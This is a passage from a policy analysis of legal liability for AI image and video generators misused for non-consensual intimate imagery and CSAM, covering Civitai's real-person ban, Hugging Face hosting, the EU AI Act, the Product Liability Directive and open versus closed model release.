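In the United States, a site that only stores a user's adapter has a stronger claim to Section 230 protection than xAI has for Grok's pictures, because someone else made the file. The protection doesn't extend to federal crimes, and the site's claim is weaker if it runs the adapter on its own computers and generates the picture for the user.

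Australia has gone furthest in regulating these sites directly. Its industry standards have a category for model distribution platforms, and some of the duties apply before anyone reports a model. According to the *Log 200 Document Set* (2026) from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, platforms may have to enforce rules against using the service for CSAM and require uploaders to reduce the risk that their models will be used to make it. They may also have to provide reporting tools and use systems that deter people from storing or sharing the material.

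### How Civitai came to ban real people

Civitai banned requests for depictions of real people from its paid market in August 2024, but didn't extend the ban to the rest of the site until May 2025.

In the meantime, the companies that processed Civitai's card payments put pressure on it. Civitai (2025) wrote in an October post that they had told it in January 2025 to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments. Civitai refused to remove all of it. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, it banned depictions of incest and several fetishes, stopped users from earning money from likenesses of real people, and made those likenesses harder to find.

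These concessions did not satisfy Civitai's payment processor. The site's notice, *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), announced that card payments would end that Friday, but the processor withdrew a day early.

On 22 May, Civitai said it would remove every model and picture of a real person, even a fully clothed one. Its *Policy Update* (2025) called the removal, which was due to be completed that week, "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". The post mentioned "an increasingly strict regulatory landscape" only after that, citing the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed three days earlier.

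Pressure from payment companies probably explains most of this decision. Neither law required Civitai to delete a model that draws an actor in a suit. The Take It Down Act covers intimate images, and its removal duty would not take effect for another year. The AI Act did not yet ban nudification. The January ultimatum came four months before Trump signed the Take It Down Act, though Congress was already considering it. Legislation may have made the processors more cautious, but Civitai did not name them, so it is hard to tell whether they feared liability, bad publicity or something else.

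Losing card payments was expensive for Civitai. The number of users buying its virtual currency fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. The threat of such a loss gives a company a reason to act long before a victim could win a lawsuit.

But the processors objected to sexual content in general, including legal pictures of invented adults, whereas NCII laws depend on whether the person shown consented. In October 2025, Civitai turned a filtered version of its site into a separate platform that had no sexual content and took cards. The main site kept its sexual content but had to rely on other payment methods, such as gift cards and cryptocurrency. Some of these may reveal less about a user than a credit card does, which could make abusers harder to trace.

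A competitor, Tensor.Art, restricted pornographic and celebrity models in July 2025. According to 404 Media (2025), it cited "mandatory requirements from credit card organizations and regulatory authorities", so it is unclear how much each contributed to the decision.

A clearer example of the law's influence came the same month, when Civitai blocked everyone in the UK and blamed the Online Safety Act, according to a copy of its notice in *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*. Civitai mentioned biometric age checks, risk assessments and personal liability for staff, and said it had looked into complying but found that it wasn't feasible. The law therefore changed where the site was available but didn't make its models safer for people elsewhere.

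Developers can put pressure on these sites too. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) says that Stability AI's new terms prohibited sexually explicit content from 31 July. Civitai then withdrew Stability AI's core models from its image generator. A developer's terms can therefore influence a large company that runs its models, though they have little effect on anonymous home users.

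### The models that moved to Hugging Face

Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files, and users organised to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000, so about a tenth had reappeared on this one site, and others may survive on private computers.

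The copies had generic names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. People who knew about the archive could find them through an index on another website. The ban made the models much harder to come across by accident but did little to stop a determined user. The ban still has some value if Kamachee and colleagues are right that small obstacles deter unskilled abusers.

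It was unclear whether the copies broke Hugging Face's rules. Its policy banned content published without the consent of the people represented, and Hawkins and colleagues think any model of an identifiable person without such consent probably violated it. 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade likeness models. The two readings differ mainly on whether a model counts as "content" or only as a tool for making it. Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. It later removed some, but not all, of the models reported to it, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

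Nobody appears to have measured whether Civitai's ban reduced the number of abusive images. Ghosh and colleagues stopped collecting data in January 2025, before the ban covered the whole site. They found that requests for depictions of real people, including sexual ones, were still on Civitai when they wrote their paper, long after the site had prohibited such requests.

In November 2025, eSafety announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms of service after the regulator raised concerns about compliance. Australians had downloaded models from sites like Hugging Face and used them to make CSAM, including images of real children. The new terms require all account holders to take steps to minimise the risk that people will use their models to make CSAM or pro-terror material. Hugging Face must enforce the terms when it learns of a breach, and could face penalties of up to A$49.5 million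 if it doesn't.

This is good evidence that a legal duty changed a host's behaviour, although the account comes from the regulator, which has an interest in showing that its rules work. The change is also modest, because it gives uploaders a duty but doesn't specify any technical safeguard. eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026) describes the duty more narrowly, as one for users who upload "powerful models". The duty doesn't cover sexual images of adults in either description.

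Apps for undressing adults were still easy to find the following summer. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) tested nine of the most popular image-editing apps on Hugging Face with an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and one plain request, and seven returned a topless version. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that only 3% of the tools had any moderation.

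*Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children referred the matter to the European Commission, the French police's reporting service and the media regulator. An American senator raised it with Hugging Face in a letter published by Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). AI Forensics later built a prototype that automatically found apps able to make synthetic sexual images, so Hugging Face would struggle to argue that screening is impossible.

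### Why a model is harder to remove than a picture

A reviewer can check a reported nude picture by looking at it, but a reported model is harder to check. If a woman finds an adapter with her name on it and suspects that someone trained it to make nude images of her, the site could test it by generating a few pictures. Mai and colleagues point out that this might create new intimate images of the victim. Methods that inspect a model without generating pictures mostly recognise broad categories, such as CSAM, rather than particular people.

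A site could check a complaint by comparing an ordinary photograph of the woman with the adapter's parameters. Researchers have partly reconstructed the faces used to train some adapters, which suggests this could work, but nobody has turned it into a reliable tool for handling complaints. A site could also delete any model that carries a complainant's name, without checking what else the model does. This would be quick and protect victims well, but it would also remove some satire and fan art, and it would not help a woman whose name the uploader had left out.

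Claims of consent are no easier to verify. Ghosh and colleagues found three requests from people who said they wanted models of themselves. When other users questioned the ethics of a fourth request, the buyer replied that the woman in the pictures was his wife. Civitai gave her no way to confirm this.

A site that has identified an abusive model still has to recognise copies of it. An exact hash identifies unchanged copies, and could have helped Hugging Face with the models from Civitai. 404 Media found those copies using Wagner and Cetinic's list of the deleted files' hashes. But merging an adapter into another model or training it a little further changes the hash, and models have no equivalent of the perceptual hashes that platforms use for pictures. Researchers are developing fingerprints meant to survive changes to a model, but Mai and colleagues consider them unreliable so far, and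 some earlier ones are easy to defeat.

Many of these problems would matter less if the law treated a model as a collection of images. A host could then be guilty of possessing CSAM if it knowingly kept a model that contained some, whatever the model's purpose. Existing guidance offers a plausible basis for this. The US Justice Department counts "data that can be converted into a visual image" as CSAM, and Ofcom takes a similar view. These rules stop offenders from escaping liability by storing their pictures in another format, such as a zip file.

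Unlike a zip file, a model usually doesn't give back the pictures that went into it, because training adjusts its parameters to reflect patterns across many pictures. But models do memorise some examples. In one study that Mai and colleagues cite, researchers tried to recover 350,000 of the most frequently repeated training images from a model and got near copies of only 109, or about 0.03%. Rarer images would presumably be even harder to recover.

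The case for treating a file as "convertible" into an image is stronger for adapters, because people often train them on a few dozen pictures and they may memorise more. But researchers haven't established how often those pictures can be recovered, or how easy recovery must be before a file counts as convertible. If one recoverable abuse image were enough, everyone who had downloaded a popular base model might unknowingly possess CSAM. If the rule covered any image a model could make, it would include pictures that have never existed. Britain's offence avoids both problems by treating the generator itself as the illegal object.

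## Whether liability favours open or closed release

Model-sharing sites can host models only because developers publish the weights. A developer worried about liability could keep its weights private and police how people use the model. It could also publish them, since it would then have no users of its own to monitor. Current law gives reasons for both choices, and which are stronger depends mostly on whether a rule bases liability on what the developer knew about misuse or on what it did to prevent it.

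### Reasons to keep a model closed

A closed provider can fix its safeguards for every user at once. An open-weight developer can publish a version with better safeguards but can't make anyone switch to it, and the people who most want the old version will keep using it.

Some legal standards assume this kind of control. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that added the EU's ban on nudification, set higher expectations for providers that keep effective control of a system, for example through a web interface. These providers' safeguards could include following up and reporting misuse. The German experts who advised developers to host their models reasoned similarly.

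Control over a model helps its developer in court only if the developer uses that control, as xAI's legal trouble over Grok shows. OpenAI controlled DALL-E 2 more carefully. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used that model to make NCII of particular people at scale, although researchers did get some sexual content past its safeguards. But OpenAI chose closed release in 2022, before most of the laws on image generators existed, so those laws can't explain the choice.

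### Reasons to publish the weights

An open-weight developer doesn't learn about individual abuses, which protects it under any liability rule that requires specific knowledge. It is also harder to trace because, as Mai and colleagues point out, people who share synthetic images rarely disclose how they made them. An invisible watermark could identify the model, but studies disagree on whether the watermark survives retraining. Liability also gives an open-weight developer little reason to add a watermark, because it would help victims find the developer.

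Article 50 of the EU's AI Act partly corrects this by requiring machine-readable labels on AI-generated content. According to the European Parliament, systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. But the label doesn't have to identify which model made the picture.

Open-weight developers can also blame whoever modified the model. Mai and colleagues cite a proposal that would limit this excuse by making liability for a retrained model depend on whether the retraining added a harmful ability the original lacked. A developer that had filtered its training data could then pass on the blame, but not if its model could already make convincing nudes before the retraining. This would reward filtering without discouraging open release.

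Some developers are hard for a court to reach. Half of the ten popular open-weight video model families that Kamachee and colleagues studied come from Chinese companies. The AI Act applies to providers wherever they are established, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but it is harder to enforce against those abroad. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists an exemption, Article 54(6), that excuses most foreign developers of open-source general-purpose models from appointing a representative in the EU. Enforcement is also a concern inside the EU. In November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing the nudification ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

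European regulators have some power over large companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which do business in Europe, but almost none over anonymous people abroad who modify models. If liability persuaded only American and European developers to close their models, users could switch to open models from elsewhere.

The lawsuits so far are consistent with publishing weights reducing a developer's legal exposure. Victims, a city and two states have sued xAI over a closed service, while the developers of the leading open-weight models don't appear to have faced comparable lawsuits over pictures their users made. But Grok posted its pictures publicly under its own name, and its owner is rich and famous, so closed release may not be what attracted the lawsuits. The newer offences aimed at generators provide no evidence either way, since Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions under them in England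 and Wales or the United States.

### Open-source systems under the AI Act

Article 2(12) of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, with exceptions that include any system falling under Article 5. Article 5 contains the bans on systems that generate NCII and CSAM, so an open-source licence doesn't exempt a nudification app from them. Kazeeva, a researcher at an Austrian software centre, complains that the Act never precisely defines which systems qualify as open source, but the definition hardly matters for these bans.

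Whether a developer has released a system at all matters much more than whether the release is open or closed. Recital 97, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, treats a model as an essential component of an AI system that becomes a system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. Under the same recital, a developer can place a general-purpose model on the market by offering it for download. But Article 5 bans placing certain systems on the market, and does not mention models.

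On that wording, the ban probably doesn't cover someone who uploads only a file of weights, but it does cover a company that offers the same weights through a user interface. Many releases fall between the two, because developers often publish weights with a short program that runs them, and sometimes with an online demonstration. The demonstration is clearly a system, and the program may be one too, since it turns a written request into a picture.

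Read literally, the rule could perversely apply the ban to a developer that releases its weights with a convenient interface and a built-in filter, but not to one that releases the weights alone.

Companies have tried similar arguments before. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) cites Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, which told privacy regulators that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from its database. Clearview kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. The paper attributes those outcomes mainly to differences in privacy law, so they don't show that the argument worked.

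If an open release does count as a system, the recitals' allowance for open-source releases applies only to correcting misuse after publication, not to preventing it. A filter that users can switch off is hardly a reliable way to prevent misuse, so the provider has to rely mainly on limits to what the weights can produce. Where the ban applies, it therefore favours closed services and filtered open weights over unfiltered open weights.

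The ban applies to release, and the recitals expressly allow providers to develop the technical ability to make such images. A company could therefore train an unfiltered model and keep it in-house.

Developers of open-source general-purpose models still have a few duties, including publishing a summary of the content they used for training, according to the European Commission's *Recital 104*. This summary might help a victim or regulator find out whether a developer trained its model on pornographic websites.

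### The new Product Liability Directive

Another European law, the revised Product Liability Directive, will let people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The official text on EUR-Lex applies it to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so it won't cover claims over models already released by then, and nobody has yet been able to test it in court.

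The Directive treats open and closed release alike, except that Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity". Its recitals, in the copy on Lexaris, class software as a product whether people download it or use it through the cloud, and treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

A hobbyist who publishes an adapter under an open-source licence and earns nothing from it should qualify for this exclusion. A company that gives its weights away to attract customers to a paid service may not, because the release is arguably part of its business. A licence that forbids commercial use or excludes certain countries may not qualify either, since open-source licences normally let anyone use the software for any purpose.

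Developers who charge nothing don't always qualify for the exclusion. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* (2024) from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial activity. An open-weight developer that asked for contact details before a download and used them for marketing might therefore lose the exclusion.

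| What the developer releases | EU ban on generators (Article 5) | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Paid online service | Applies | Applies |
| Free app with open weights, from a company | Applies | Probably applies if it supports the company's business |
| Bare open weights, from a company | Probably doesn't apply directly | May apply, for example if the model is a component of a commercial app |
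| Bare open-source weights, from a hobbyist with no commercial activity | Probably doesn't apply directly | Doesn't apply |

The Directive also exposes manufacturers to more liability if they keep control of a product after release. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, but it loses that defence if the defect comes from software or missing safety updates within its control. A closed provider clearly has that control. An open-weight developer could argue that it does not control downloaded copies, but a court might respond that the developer could have published an update.

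All this may matter less for NCII than it seems, because the Directive covers only certain kinds of damage. It compensates medically recognised psychological harm, but not an invasion of privacy alone. A woman diagnosed with depression after someone published a deepfake of her could have a claim. One who was humiliated and lost clients, but had no diagnosis, would probably have to rely on national law.

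### Which video models people use for sexual content

The best data on how people use open-weight models comes from Kamachee and colleagues' study of video generators. They included every general-purpose video model released since 2024 with more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025, ten families in all. They searched for each name on three ordinary Reddit forums and three sexual ones, all with over 100,000 members, and ran similar searches on Civitai and a site that archives its models.

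Each column of the table shows how the search results divided among the ten families, in per cent.

| Model family | Reddit, ordinary | Reddit, sexual | Civitai and archive models, ordinary | Civitai and archive models, sexual | Civitai videos, ordinary | Civitai videos, sexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 15.8 | 40.1 | 41.2 | 62.0 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| Stable Video Diffusion (Stability AI) | 24.0 | 45.5 | 8.8 | 7.8 | No data | No data |
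| HunyuanVideo (Tencent) | 8.7 | 6.0 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| LTX-Video (Lightricks) | 10.9 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| The other six | 40.7 | 7.9 | 23.8 | 8.5 | Under 0.1 | Under 0.1 |

Two model families account for about 86% of the hits on the sexual forums, so the choices of a few developers could matter a great deal. But the evidence that Wan is especially suited to sexual content is mixed. Its share of sexual hits was 2.5 times its share of ordinary hits on Reddit, and 1.5 times for models on Civitai and the archive. The two shares were almost the same for videos on Civitai, where Wan dominates sexual video largely because it dominates all video.

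These figures measure pornography, most of which may be legal. Kamachee and colleagues assumed that a model's popularity for sexual content roughly tracks its use for NCII, because searching for NCII itself would have raised ethical and legal problems. The assumption is plausible, but a model could be popular for videos of invented adults and rarely used on photographs of real women. The searches counted mentions rather than videos, and a few of the model names, such as Cosmos and Mochi, are also ordinary words. The study also left out videos made by animating an image model's output, which are a substantial part of the total.

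The main limitation for comparing open and closed release is that all ten families are open. Kamachee and colleagues checked one closed model, Grok Imagine. It accounted for 12.7% of the sexual discussions in their Reddit sample, and its share of sexual hits was 0.58 times its share of ordinary hits. In that comparison they give Wan a ratio of 1.39, not 2.5, so the two analyses don't seem to use the same counts. They collected the data in November 2025, a month before the misuse of Grok on X became widespread.

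The study is a small test of one easy legal precaution, forbidding NCII in a model's licence. Stable Video Diffusion's licence does this in two sections, and the model still had the largest share of hits on the sexual forums.

### Release decisions that mention the law

Tencent's licence for HunyuanVideo grants no rights in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. The licence gives no reason, but all three have strict rules on AI, privacy or synthetic sexual images, so Tencent probably excluded them because of their laws. It has used the same exclusion for language models and for models that make 3D objects, which suggests that it wants to avoid regulation in general rather than that it is concerned about deepfakes in particular.

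The decision also has a commercial side. Tencent charges nothing for the weights, so it loses little by excluding three places where compliance might be expensive. Under the same licence, companies with more than 100 million monthly users must ask for separate permission, which protects Tencent from large competitors. The exclusion doesn't change the model, though. Somebody in Paris can still download it, and a victim there could argue that Tencent knew this would happen.

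Meta has been more open about its reasons. In 2024 it withheld from the EU its new models that could interpret images, citing the "unpredictable" regulatory environment there. This is a clear case of a developer citing law for a release decision, but the law had nothing to do with sexual imagery. Meta was in a dispute with European regulators about training on its users' posts, and the models don't generate images. Meta was also lobbying for looser rules and had an interest in blaming the existing ones.

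Stability AI delayed the release of its weights without excluding anyone. It offered Stable Diffusion 3 through a paid interface in April 2024 and published the weights of a smaller version in June. The company said it wanted to keep improving the model before the open release. The delay also meant that customers had to pay for access for two months, and it kept the larger version exclusive for longer.

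None of these companies attributed its decision to liability for users' sexual images. They may still have discussed it privately, since a company has little to gain from announcing that it expects lawsuits over its product.

### How much harm an open model adds

Defenders of open models point out that people could make fake nudes before these models existed. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues generalise this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They think policy should depend on marginal risk, the harm an open model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models and older tools. To estimate it, an analyst has to identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, look for evidence of additional harm, assess how easily society could defend against it, and state any assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to estimate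 the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons.

For sexual imagery, the answer depends heavily on what open models are compared with. Compared with the tools of 2021, the first open image models probably added a lot of harm. According to Kamachee and colleagues, photo editing took time and skill, and older image generators gave inconsistent results. A month after Stable Diffusion's release in August 2022, users could personalise an image model with three to five pictures of someone. By September 2023, 34 providers of synthetic NCII were attracting more than 24 million visitors a month. The timing is consistent with open models contributing to the growth of these services, but they may not account for all of it because nudification tools had been spreading since 2017.

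Releasing another open model adds much less risk of abuse when people already have similar ones. If abusers can keep using Wan, a developer that withholds a similar model gives up the benefits of openness and may prevent very little abuse.

Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it. They argue that small obstacles still deter casual abusers, many of them teenagers. These obstacles matter more as the victims shift from celebrities to other people, because someone who wants a picture of a classmate may be less determined than someone who runs a deepfake site. In one study of 4chan that Mai and colleagues cite, 55.8% of the people targeted for nudification were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research.

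They also argue that early releases shape what comes later. Developers kept using the original LAION dataset until its cleaned version came out in 2024, and people still use models trained on the original. A community builds its adapters and instructions around the first good model it gets, so a careless release can have effects for years. If the next few generations of models have better safeguards, abusers should be left with increasingly dated tools.

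This reply is convincing for a developer whose new model would be clearly better than existing ones, but weaker for one that is only catching up with Wan. Nobody has measured the difference well, partly because researchers can't run a trial in which volunteers try to make illegal images.

Open models also have benefits that a liability rule could destroy. Kamachee and colleagues criticise these developers but credit open weights with spreading power more widely and enabling independent safety research. For example, the methods for resisting retraining and for recognising CSAM adapters came from experiments on Stable Diffusion and other open models.

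### Staged release and filtered weights

Staged release is an option between a permanently closed service and immediate publication of a model's weights. The developer first offers the model to a small group of testers, then as a public service, perhaps with a tool for retraining it on the company's own servers. At each stage, the developer can monitor what people try to make. If many try to undress people in photographs, it can suppress that ability in the weights before publishing them.

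A staged release helps only if the developer looks for abuse during it. Stability AI ran a beta test before releasing the first Stable Diffusion, but Kamachee and colleagues found no report that the testing covered NCII. None of the ten video developers they studied mentioned a staged release.

Under a negligence rule, a careful trial period before publishing a model's weights helps the developer, because it is good evidence of reasonable care. Under a knowledge rule, a trial can count against the developer, as testing can, because a victim could use its records as evidence if the developer published the weights without fixing a problem they showed. Lawmakers could remove this disadvantage by giving a safe harbour to developers that ran a trial, fixed the serious failures it revealed and documented the results.

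Staged release is also easier for a large company. A university group may not be able to afford to host a video model for months, a burden Kamachee and colleagues warn policymakers about. Filtering the training data may suit such groups better because it doesn't require running a service, although retraining can undo it.

Some developers combine several of these measures. Black Forest Labs, the German company behind Flux, published the weights of an image editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, in 2025. It said it had filtered sexual content from the training data and retrained the model to resist making NCII and CSAM. Its licence requires users to run filters or review the results by hand, and the company said it might check on known users at random. It can't check on users it doesn't know about, but businesses that build apps on the model are identifiable. The company also sells access to its models, so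 it may profit from a reputation for safety whatever the law requires.
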